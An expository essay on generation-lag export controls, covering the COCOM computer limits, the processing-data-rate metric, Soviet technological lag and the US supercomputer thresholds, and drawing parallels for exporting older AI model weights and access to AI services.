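# Generation-lag export rules and what they imply for sharing older AI models

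## What a generation-lag rule is and how it can erode

A generation-lag rule is an export control that permits the transfer of a technology only when the item trails the best available by a set margin, so the foreign buyer gets an older version while the holder keeps the newest. It is looser than the many export controls that prohibit transfers outright. The United States and its allies applied such rules to computers through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted exports to communist countries until 1994. Taiwan requires its chipmakers to keep their overseas factories a generation or two behind those at home. A state could treat AI models the same way by withholding frontier models (the most capable at a given date) and allowing the export of trailing-edge models, which were once at or near the frontier but which newer models have since overtaken.

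### Why share the older version at all

The holder of a leading technology wants both to sell it and to stay ahead of its buyers. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described export control policy as a matter of "balancing conflicting national interests". An earlier National Academies report argued that the West relied on better military equipment, and that controlling advanced dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) protected that advantage. It added that control was getting harder as information spread and more countries learned to manufacture.

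Sales bring revenue and can also bring influence, because a buyer who builds on foreign equipment finds it costly to switch. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made this argument unusually bluntly in July 2025, when Washington moved to let the chip designer Nvidia resume sales of an AI chip called the H20 to China. He said the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). China would get roughly the "fourth best" chip.

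An offer of older technology also brings no influence if the recipient's government turns it down. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* reports Lutnick's statement at a later Senate hearing that Chinese cloud companies wanted a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, and that Beijing had not let them buy it because it wanted investment to stay with domestic industry.

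It is also unclear how large a lead is enough. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He dropped that premise for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the new aim was as large a lead as possible. Three years later, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described the H20 decision as an apparent attempt to return to the sliding scale from what it called "freeze-in-place" controls.

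### Two designs and how each one fails

A *fixed threshold* is a limit that officials set as an absolute number, which stays the same until they change it. One example is an income-tax threshold that a parliament never adjusts for inflation. As wages rise, a tax meant for the rich eventually applies to schoolteachers too.

A *relative lag* is a limit set one or two generations behind the current best. If the best is N, the limit is N-1 or N-2, and it rises automatically as the best improves. Similarly, a child who gets the parent's old phone each time the parent buys a new one is always one phone behind, but after ten years the child's phone is far better than the one the parent had at the start.

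The tax threshold fails because ordinary cases come to exceed it. American supercomputer controls had the same problem by 1991, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). The controls applied from 100 million floating-point operations per second, and experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle. The subpanel, whose report is separate from the main panel's findings, called for serious consideration of a relative threshold that would cover only the most powerful n percent of machines.

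Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar comparison for AI regulation, where governments use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its power. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. They expect between 103 and 306 to exceed it by the end of 2028. Over the same period, they expect the number above 10^26, the threshold in an export framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days, to rise from 2 to between 45 and 148. If the threshold instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The forecasts extrapolate from 2017–2023 data and the ranges are wide, but the contrast between fixed and relative thresholds does not depend on the exact figures.

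The steady count helps the agency that has to do the counting, but it doesn't measure how capable the models below the line are. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training computation grows by a factor of four to five each year. If that continues, a line set at one tenth of the largest run will rise at the same rate, and a model just under the line in 2028 will have used roughly 60 to 125 times the computation of one just under it in 2025. A relative lag therefore fails because the absolute capability it releases keeps rising, even though the line never becomes outdated the way a fixed threshold does when an office desktop counts as a "supercomputer".

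A law can contain both a fixed threshold and a standard that moves with the field. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training passed 10^25 operations, and also defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. As the field improves, a model just over the compute threshold will still be covered by it long after the model has stopped matching the most advanced ones.

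### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose performance doubles every *d* years, both for the best products and for ordinary ones. Let *P* be the performance of mass-market goods today, *F* the performance of the best, and *T* a fixed threshold somewhere between them. After *t* years ordinary goods perform at P × 2^(t/d). Set that equal to T and solve, and ordinary goods reach the line after

t = d × log₂(T/P).

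The logarithm just counts doublings. The same reasoning run backwards from the best product gives the distance between the line and the frontier: the best stood at T some

d × log₂(F/T)

years ago.

Suppose performance doubles every two years, ordinary machines are at 100 units, the best are at 3,200, and officials set the threshold at 800. Ordinary machines will reach the threshold in six years, because going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings. The threshold starts four years behind the best machines, because going from 800 to 3,200 takes two. Six years later, the best machines are at 25,600 and the threshold is ten years behind them. Unless officials raise it, the threshold falls another year behind the best machines each year, so for exporters the rule in effect tightens even though nobody decided to tighten it.

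Raising the threshold helps less than it seems to. Even a tenfold increase covers only 3.3 doublings, or about six and a half years at this pace.

For a relative lag of *L* years the relevant quantity is the performance gap, 2^(L/d). How much a year's delay withholds depends entirely on the pace of progress:

| Doubling time | Gap from a one-year lag | Time for ordinary goods to reach a threshold eight times above them |
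|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 6 years |
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 4 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 11 months |

The figure of 24 months is a conventional round number for computer hardware. The figure of 16 months follows from workstation prices quoted by the National Academies subpanel, which fell from about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 to under $750 in 1990. The last row gives the recent pace of AI models on largely software tasks, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation METR. The report measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability.

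That pace seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error of that size would put the one-year gap between eightfold and thirteenfold. It is less clear what a tenfold gap means in terms of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same lag can therefore withhold a larger step in difficulty at some times than at others.

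A relative lag only delays the release of a given capability, by exactly L, whatever the pace of progress. Faster progress widens the gap between the best product and the newest one the rule releases, as the table shows, but it also means that any given level of performance is released sooner. Suppose some use becomes dangerous at sixteen times today's best performance, which is four doublings away. If performance doubles every 24 months, the best product reaches that level in eight years, and a one-year lag rule releases it after nine. If performance doubles every 3.6 months, the best product reaches that level in just over fourteen months, and the rule releases it a year later, just over two years from now.

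When a rule counts in generations, the length of the delay depends on the producer's schedule. A two-generation lag lasts four years if each generation takes two years. If generations start to take three years, the lag grows to six, with no change to the text of the rule. The subpanel proposed counting in years instead, through a "sunset" provision that would free a product automatically after a set period unless an agency objected. The period would depend on price, perhaps ten years for a machine costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less, with five years for unclassified software.

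### Machines, know-how, files and services

The formulas are based only on how advanced a technology is, but the form in which the recipient gets it affects what they can do with it just as much.

The simplest case is a finished machine. It stays in one place, it wears out, and the seller can keep track of it if it is large and rare enough. The National Academies subpanel used the term "high-walls" for products like supercomputers, which makers built in small numbers and had to keep servicing. A buyer without its own engineers has reason to follow the rules if the seller can withdraw support. But a buyer can make up for older machines by ordering more of them. If new machines are 1.4 times as powerful, fourteen older ones match ten new ones on any work that divides neatly among them, and a rule about generations doesn't limit how many the buyer orders. This is why the House Select Committee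 on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted a cap on quantity alongside any limit on chip quality, holding China's total AI computing power to at most 10% of America's.

Sharing know-how differs from sharing a finished machine because it can change the recipient's own rate of progress. A design, a manufacturing process or factory equipment lets the recipient make more machines and perhaps learn to make better ones. The subpanel wanted to free old computers from controls automatically, but it refused to do the same for the equipment that makes them. That equipment stays useful for much longer, because older components still have to be produced, and denying it holds back the recipient's own industry. The subpanel wanted each piece to require an individual licence for the life of the equipment.

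The weights of an AI model are files containing the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The subpanel observed that software is easy to conceal and duplicate, and that once a single copy is in the wrong hands, sending it abroad is trivial. This is largely true of weights too. The subpanel saw only two sensible policies, total decontrol for readily available software and tight control for the rest. A lag rule for weights is an awkward compromise between the two. It can set the release date, but after that date the weights cannot be recalled, and only the recipient's hardware limits the number of copies in use.

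When a provider sells access to a service, it keeps the machine or the model file. The House committee pointed out that cloud companies can check who their customers are, log each job and shut out military users. The provider can also end access, whereas nobody can take back a model file once it has been shared. Giving a recipient the weights of a two-year-old model is therefore quite different from giving them an account to use it.

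### Foreign availability and effective lag

Everything so far has assumed that the holder is the only source, but a recipient may be able to get a comparable product elsewhere. American law calls this *foreign availability*, and a finding of it can serve as a ground for lifting a control. *Foreign availability described*, part of the regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires the item to be comparable in quality to the American one, come from a non-American source, be "available-in-fact" to the country in question, and exist in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. BIS considers an item available-in-fact if the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country.

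Each element is open to dispute. The National Academies subpanel called the assessment procedure "seriously flawed". Key terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition, and each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns. The process also required evidence that a product was already in use in the countries the controls targeted, so it could take effect only after the fact.

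The *effective lag*, a more general measure than the legal test, is the gap in practice between the holder's best goods and the best the recipient can obtain or build by any route. Suppose a rule permits exports of goods three years behind the holder's best, the recipient's own industry is five years behind, and a third country sells goods four years behind. The permitted exports reduce the effective lag from four years to three. If the third country then improves until its goods are only two years behind, the effective lag falls to two years even with the rule in place, and the rule's only remaining effect is to keep the holder's firms out of the market.

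The House Select Committee on the CCP made the first half of this argument against the H20 sale in July 2025. It argued that the H20 should be judged against the chips China could get at home on a relevant scale, which were far worse, rather than against the best American chip. The following month it proposed a "rolling technical threshold", which would let American firms sell only chips marginally better than the best China could produce in commercial quantities. That threshold would move with China's progress, regardless of America's. A limit based on China's chips and one based on America's would allow the same chip only by coincidence, but Lutnick had mixed the two in a single interview. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and he also described the chip on offer as America's fourth best.

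An export limit that rises with the recipient's own technology has its own drawback. The Rhodium Group analysts argued that if better Chinese chips lead Washington to permit better exports, Beijing gains both better domestic chips and looser export restrictions by backing its chipmakers.

For AI models, the shortest route around a lag rule may be very short, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A government's limits on its own firms' exports do not restrict foreign publishers, so no lag rule can keep the effective lag larger than the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model from any country.

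## COCOM's limits on computers sold to communist countries

COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1990 its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them; each government followed COCOM's decisions voluntarily and punished offending firms under its own laws. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the founders had even put their agreement in writing. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace the export control policy to NATO's choice in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons instead of more of them. That choice also committed the members to developing new generations of technology to stay ahead.

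### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

COCOM kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, including computers. Its strictest part barred a sale unless the other members agreed to an exception. Other parts allowed sales up to a set quantity, or if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used the goods. Members revised the lists every three or four years, so a threshold could fall well behind the market between reviews.

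A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed machine in the meantime asked its government to seek a one-time exception. Delegates considered these requests weekly and had to approve them unanimously, which they nearly always did. They rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These counts cover all goods. For computers, the Office of Technology Assessment gave only dollar values. COCOM approved computer exceptions worth $21 million in 1971 and $168 million in 1977, and from 1973 computers made up at least half the value of all exceptions. The approval rate somewhat overstates COCOM's leniency, because governments often settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them, but in the 1970s the embargo mostly meant that firms had to ask permission to sell computers.

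COCOM's rules called for a decision on an export request within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States had the worst record of meeting these deadlines. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) recounts that the French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data applied in May 1975 to sell China a Cyber 172 for oil exploration. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, after long negotiations over safeguards. The machine reached China in September 1979, more than four years after the application, a delay as long as many deliberate lags.

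French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members also used their vetoes for commercial advantage. They said a country that lacked a product would block another member's sale of it until its own firms had caught up. If the officials were right, the lag COCOM imposed depended partly on how quickly firms in its slower member countries caught up.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, COCOM members agreed not to propose exceptions for it while the occupation lasted. This lengthened the lag on Soviet purchases without changing the limits on the control lists.

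### How officials measured a computer

COCOM's main yardstick for computers was the processing data rate (PDR), in millions of bits per second. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a review for the US Commerce Department, set out how it worked and where it went wrong. Officials calculated one rate for whole-number arithmetic and another for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, and took the higher of the two. Each rate divides the number of bits the machine handles by the time it needs. For whole numbers the formula was

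PDR = (0.85a + 0.15m + 0.55n) / (0.85t₁ + 0.15t₂).

Here *a* and *m* are the lengths in bits of an addition and a multiplication instruction, *n* is the length of the number they work on, and t₁ and t₂ are the times the two operations take. The weights correspond to 85 additions for every 15 multiplications. Suppose a computer uses 32-bit instructions and 16-bit numbers, adds in one microsecond and multiplies in three. The numerator is 40.8 bits and the denominator is 1.3 microseconds, which gives a PDR of about 31.

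The formula suited a machine with one processor doing arithmetic, and it did not count other kinds of work. It rated machines by their performance on short numbers, although many scientific calculations need longer ones. It also made little sense for designs that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once.

The worst gap concerned machines with several processors. If the processors shared a main memory, officials took the fastest one's rate and added 75% of each of the others. If each had its own memory, they treated every processor as a separate computer. Lawrence tested this against the 1987 limits for China, which allowed a PDR of 100 with a fairly large memory or 155 with a smaller one. A machine with sixteen linked processors, each rated at 88, passed because each counted separately, although their rates add up to 1,408. A machine with two of the same processors and a shared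 memory failed, because its combined rating was 154 and it had too much memory for the 155 limit. Changes in computer design had weakened the limit without any official deciding to relax it.

### From 8 to 48

A PDR figure in the sources can be the level below which a firm needed no licence, the level up to which it could expect to get one, or the level above which a sale was practically impossible. News reports often call all three "the limit".

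The earliest American figures are for the ceiling below which a sale could be approved more easily. In March 1974 President Nixon raised that ceiling from 8 to 32. The text of his decision survives in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). Below 32, COCOM was to approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer, the buyer promised peaceful use and the seller inspected the machine regularly, usually every month. Above 32, officials would review each case and allow only "demonstrably peaceful" uses. The decision kept much tighter restrictions on the technology for making computers, and it was only the American position for that year's COCOM review.

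COCOM's next big revision came in July 1984 and took effect on 1 January 1985. Members removed controls on computers with a PDR below 2 and a small memory. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, listed the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80 among them. COCOM freed these machines because of foreign availability, meaning that manufacturers all over the world already made and sold them. It also freed computers with a PDR of up to 28 if they were built into other products that themselves needed no licence.

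The tiers above that still required a licence. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) reported that each government could decide for itself on machines rated between 5 and 15, as long as it told COCOM each month what its firms had sold. Machines rated between 28 and 48 went through a 30-day COCOM review that favoured approval if the buyer was suitable. Sales of machines rated 48 or higher needed a general exception, which any of the 15 members could veto.

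Officials in Washington disagreed about what 48 meant. The Defense Department called it a "red line" above which mainframes (large central computers) effectively could not go to the Soviet bloc. Commerce officials replied that COCOM had explicitly rejected a red line, and that 48 was an informal level at which scrutiny increased. The difference probably mattered little for the Soviet Union itself while members were proposing no exceptions.

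The 28-to-48 tier closely resembles the easier procedure of 1974, so it is fair to compare their ceilings. The ceiling rose by 50% in a decade, a little over half a doubling. Computers improved much faster than that, so the machines that firms could easily sell were much further behind the best at the end of the decade than at the start.

### The China Green Line

COCOM also set different lags for different destinations. Its members applied more generous limits, known as the "Green Line", to China to help it modernise. In May 1990 the Green Line limit for computers was a PDR of 550.

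COCOM members had earlier been stricter with China than with the Soviet Union. They restricted trade with China more tightly during the Korean War, ended that policy in 1957, and introduced a new version in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Gong describes how Japan, Britain and France, which all wanted to sell to China, pressed for its removal. By March 1975 members had dropped the stricter treatment for all 42 items it covered except computers. According to *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, by an earlier US House select committee, China began in 1981 to get better technology than the Soviet Union did.

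Some time before May 1990, Tech Monitor reported that the limit for China had risen from 285 to 550, and the limit for the Eastern bloc from 48 to 78. China could therefore buy machines about seven times as powerful as the Eastern bloc could, a gap of 2.8 doublings. If computing power doubled every 16 months, as it did for workstations in the late 1980s, the Eastern bloc was almost four years behind China in what it could buy. With the conventional doubling time of 24 months, it was more than five and a half years behind.

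A lag that depends on the destination works only if the goods stay there. West German officials warned in 1979 that technology sold to Eastern Europe might reach the Soviet Union. British officials made a similar argument in 1990, in interviews summarised in the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. They thought East European promises not to pass equipment on were suspect at best, and they doubted that anyone would pay for inspections, which would have to continue for the life of each machine.

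### The collapse of the line, 1989–1991

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and COCOM soon loosened its limits. On 2 May 1990 the White House (1990) proposed that COCOM remove controls on all computers up to a PDR of 275, halfway to the Green Line, and favour licences for civilian buyers up to the Green Line.

COCOM went further when it met in June. Tech Monitor reported that from 1 July firms could sell computers rated up to 275 with hardly any restrictions. This covered most personal computers then on sale and business machines such as IBM's AS/400. Firms could also apply for licences to sell computers rated up to 1,000, which included some large IBM mainframes. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had agreed to prevent re-exports, would get favourable treatment for computers rated up to 2,000.

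| Date | Destination | No licence needed | Licence obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | Soviet bloc | below 2 | up to 48 |
| Shortly before May 1990 | Soviet bloc | – | up to 78 |
| Shortly before May 1990 | China | – | up to 550 |
| July 1990 | Soviet bloc | up to 275 | up to 1,000 |
| July 1990 | Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia | up to 275 | up to 2,000 |

The table gives PDR in millions of bits per second. It leaves out exceptions, which members could still approve for computers above the 1985 licensing ceilings.

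Between January 1985 and July 1990, the licensing ceiling for the Soviet bloc rose about 21-fold. Most of the rise came in a single step, from 78 to 1,000, just after the political upheaval. COCOM therefore probably wasn't just keeping up with technology, although the ceiling's average pace of one doubling every 15 months was close to the 16-month pace for workstations. The licence-free level rose even more, by a factor of at least 137.

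The White House justified the change by saying that it wanted to reflect the changes in Eastern Europe and help those countries modernise, and that personal computers were "readily available throughout the world anyway". Availability explains why the limits had to be loosened at some point. It doesn't explain the timing very well, since Reppert (1988), in *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*, had already reported a National Research Council panel's finding that mass-market computers were "effectively uncontrollable".

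Availability also can't explain why Poland could now apply for computers twice as powerful as the Soviet Union could. A French foreign ministry official told the National Academies' delegation that Soviet military capabilities had not decreased, but that Soviet intentions had become less threatening. China's special treatment was political too. According to the House committee, there was no further relaxation specifically for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A year later, the ceiling for Poland was nearly four times the Green Line.

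In 1991 COCOM members replaced the industrial list with a shorter "core list". The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) describe the June 1990 cut as 33%, and Fitzwater, the president's press secretary, put the 1991 cut at a further 50%, so about a third of the controls in place before June 1990 remained. Most of the computers the United States was then exporting no longer needed a licence.

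### The 12.5 MTOPS line

By the start of 1993 American officials were using a new measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Any computer above 12.5 MTOPS needed a licence for export. This was a licensing line and not a ban, and it applied to many more destinations than the communist countries. (The United States had separate and much higher MTOPS limits for supercomputers.)

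The Washington Monthly later reported that officials had based the licensing line of 12.5 MTOPS on the technology of 1990. That was the speed of an ordinary computer with Intel's 486 chip. By the summer of 1993, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce machines with Intel's Pentium and Digital Equipment's Alpha chips, which would reach up to 200 MTOPS, 16 times the licensing line.

Officials had set this limit at roughly the speed of ordinary computers, so an ordinary new computer needed a licence almost from the start. Tech Monitor reported that in about a year from September 1992, the government processed 6,174 licence applications, worth $3.24 billion, for machines of up to 67 MTOPS.

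Officials raised the limit to 67 MTOPS in August 1993. The American Electronics Association had asked for 210, arguing that firms in Taiwan, India and South Korea, which were not bound by COCOM's rules, could already build such machines. The new limit did not automatically apply to sales to the communist and former communist countries on COCOM's list, because the other members had to agree. If they did not agree within four months, American law required the United States to raise the limit for those countries on its own.

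In September 1993 President Clinton announced a new limit of 500 MTOPS, which was 40 times the limit at the start of the year but only 2.5 times the speed of the new processors. If speeds doubled every 16 months, the best processors would reach the new limit in about 21 months.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The effective lag also depended on what the Soviet Union could build, copy or smuggle. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the most detailed estimate of how far Soviet industry trailed. It compared the dates on which American and Soviet makers first delivered civilian products that did the same job, and put the Soviet lag at three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and minicomputers, seven to eight for mainframes and about ten for high-performance magnetic disks. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the Cray-1, an American supercomputer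 first delivered in 1976.

A first delivery date doesn't show how many machines followed or how well they worked. The analysts thought quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the mainframe lag. Makers outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

Later estimates show no sign of the Soviet Union catching up. The 1988 National Research Council panel put the lag at about five to ten years in many computer technologies. In 1991 the National Academies put it at five to ten years or more in most key technologies. They also cited a Defense Department comparison of 20 militarily important fields, which found the United States ahead in 15 in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. These estimates all come from American officials or their advisers and probably rely on some of the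 same intelligence, so they support each other less than they seem to.

The ES-1060, a Soviet mainframe of the late 1970s, allows a rough comparison between the Soviet Union's own machines and COCOM's ceiling. According to Soviet and East European literature, it took 0.25 to 0.30 microseconds to add two numbers and 1.5 to 1.8 to multiply them. With 32-bit instructions and 16-bit numbers, the whole-number formula gives a PDR of 78 to 93. The CIA thought the published speeds too optimistic, and this calculation leaves out some of the official adjustments. Even with a large discount, the machine comes out near or above the ceiling of 48 that COCOM set several years later.

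If that is roughly right, the machines Western firms could easily sell in 1985 were no faster than the best Soviet factories could already make. A Soviet buyer would have gained reliability, software and a larger supply of machines, but not top speed. This fits the CIA's judgement that high-priority Soviet projects had enough computers and everybody else went short. As another rough indication, *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology*, a 1988 essay, says the West lifted its restriction on a given computer technology after five years on average. Soviet industry was five to ten years behind, so a five-year lag would have released Western products about when Soviet equivalents appeared, or somewhat earlier.

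### Copying and smuggling

Soviet engineers copied American computers on a large scale. The Ryad series, the Soviet bloc's standard mainframes, followed IBM's System/360 and then its System/370. The SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers followed Digital Equipment's PDP-11 closely enough to run its software unchanged. Copying saved much of the cost of research and gave the engineers a stock of ready-made programs. But they could start only after the original machine existed, and the CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to work out the design of a single American microprocessor. Factories then had to learn to produce it. Engineers could copy software without working out its design or learning to manufacture it.

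Soviet agencies obtained the originals through espionage, illegal sales, diversion through other countries, and legal purchases from countries outside COCOM, according to the National Academies. By 1990 diversion and legal purchases accounted for most successful acquisitions. For example, a Soviet buyer could legally buy a personal computer made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, as long as it contained no controlled American parts.

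The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* used Soviet documents that a KGB officer had passed to the West. Between 1976 and 1980, the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry, and about 70% of the items it obtained in the West were under export control. The proportion was about the same in 1981–85, when Western controls were stricter. Soviet agencies could therefore obtain controlled items in quantity under both sets of controls, but the steady proportion doesn't show whether the stricter controls reduced the total or stopped the programme from getting some of the items it sought.

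### Controls or Soviet institutions

The CIA's analysts mostly blamed the Soviet system, rather than the export controls, for the gap. Central planners could not adapt quickly to changes in design, so new products often lacked critical components. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, gained little from taking risks, and let quality suffer. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Soviet officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

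The best evidence for this view is a factory in Yerevan, where the Soviet Union obtained the technology and still fell short. A Japanese firm built the plant to make plated-wire memory, a durable type of computer memory with military uses, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than a twentieth of its capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

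Others give the controls more credit. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls them successful, but accepts that they worked better because the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West. Cappiello (2010), in a history thesis on the 1960s, concludes that Western controls and the policies the Soviets adopted in response together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. CIA analysts expected that getting complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West would narrow a specific gap, at least for a time. The 1988 panel likewise thought that Western technology for direct production would help the Soviets "tremendously".

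The two explanations are compatible because they concern different ways of getting better computers. Weak institutions slowed the Soviet Union's efforts to develop its own computers and to make them from Western designs. They did not stop a ministry from buying a finished IBM mainframe, so the controls mattered for purchases. A gap of five to ten years therefore required obstacles to developing computers, making them from Western designs and buying them. If Soviet industry had been as good as Japan's, COCOM's ceiling would have made little difference. Without the ceiling, the Soviet Union could have bought computers closer to the frontier for the fields it cared about most, though probably not for the whole economy. British industrialists who wanted to sell to Eastern Europe in 1990 admitted that their customers were short of foreign currency.

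The military value of the gap is harder to establish. The CIA's analysts said they rarely found computer technology holding back a specific Soviet weapons programme. They were more confident about the most demanding uses, such as ballistic missile defence, where they thought the lack of fast machines had prevented, delayed or weakened Soviet systems.

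## The American limit on supercomputer exports

The United States controlled supercomputers separately from the ordinary computers covered by COCOM's PDR limits and the 12.5 MTOPS licensing line. It was the only source of the fastest machines until Japanese firms began building competing ones in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports. The limit that grew out of this agreement is unusually well documented because Congress later made the president justify each increase and had its auditors check the reasons.

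### The arrangement with Japan

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that for its first seven years the arrangement covered a list of about ten named computers, the fastest then available. Officials applied the controls to any new model that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops). Buyers in riskier countries had to accept safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, and software that audited its activity.

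Washington never published the terms. Commerce officials dealt informally with the few manufacturers, who came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that Japanese firms had an easier time. In 1988 Congress required a public definition of a supercomputer, and that December the Commerce Department proposed 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, by then a twelve-year-old design. Manufacturers objected that the figure was too low. In January 1990 the department proposed three levels, of 100, 150 and 300 Mflops. The strictness of the safeguards varied by level, depending mainly on the destination.

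In June 1991 the two governments dropped the list of names and agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS (roughly equivalent to Mflops for this purpose). Each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications. That same year, a National Academies subpanel chaired by Seymour Goodman advised against static limits and wanted a higher threshold for countries of moderate concern than for those of serious concern. The new agreement varied the safeguards by country, but its threshold was still fixed, at about twice the level the subpanel had called obsolete.

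Workstations soon exceeded the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products exceeded it. His administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS that September. Talks with Japan led to a limit of 1,500 MTOPS, which took effect in February 1994. This was almost eight times the limit of less than three years earlier.

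### A floor, a ceiling and a line between them

A year later the administration began another review, which included the Stanford study. Goodman and his co-authors had about three months for the study. They wanted a method officials could repeat, so that revisions to the limit would not depend on how hard the industry pressed for them.

They started from three premises: some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make it possible to control them. If either of the first two is false, there is no reason to have a limit, and if the third is false, there is no way to enforce one.

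The premises give a range for the limit. Let *U* be the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically control, and let *D* be the performance of the best computers already available in countries of concern. The floor is whichever is larger:

floor = max(U, D).

A limit below the floor restricts computing power that the buyer can get anyway. Some military applications need more computing power than the floor, and the ceiling is the amount that the least demanding of them requires. A limit above the ceiling allows the export of computers powerful enough for that application.

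To find *U*, Goodman and colleagues looked at a computer's size, how many had been sold, how many dealers handled it and how easily owners could upgrade it. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, by which time workstation makers had often sold 70–90% of all the units they ever would. The floor therefore stayed about two years behind the newest widely sold machines. *D* mattered less because Chinese and Indian machines were well below the floor of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS that they calculated for mid-1995. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its state tests in 1992, reached 400 Mflops, and India's Param 8600 of the same year reached about 1,500.

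To find the ceiling, they asked people who worked on military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, and looked up its rating. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed. A computer that takes a month to break a code may be useless to an army that needs the message within 24 hours. The computing power required for a given job tends to fall over the years as programmers find better methods, while the floor rises, so the floor eventually passes each job's requirement. Meanwhile, new and more demanding applications appear.

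The interviews and a Defense Department database of about 700 applications showed two clusters. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included radar signal processing and the design of acoustic sensors. The other, at 10,000 and above, included military weather forecasting and simulations of nuclear explosions. A limit of 7,000 would protect nearly everything that a limit of 4,000 would. But the authors expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A limit of 7,000 would therefore last about eighteen months, and they advised officials to redo the analysis at least once a year.

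They also described how the approach could fail. In 1995 the floor was close to the median of the Top500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful computer installations, so about 250 installations were still clearly worth controlling. If the industry stopped building special machines and began assembling large computers from ordinary parts, the gap between the floor and the fastest computers would close, leaving no level at which to set a limit.

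The weakest part of the study was its evidence for the floor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical support for calling these computers uncontrollable. For instance, the study said that a model becomes hard to track once its makers have sold between 200 and several thousand units, which is a very wide range. The study did not estimate what tracking would cost or assess what China or Russia could do with the machines, although the government had asked for that assessment. Goodman answered that the government did not collect the information needed to make it.

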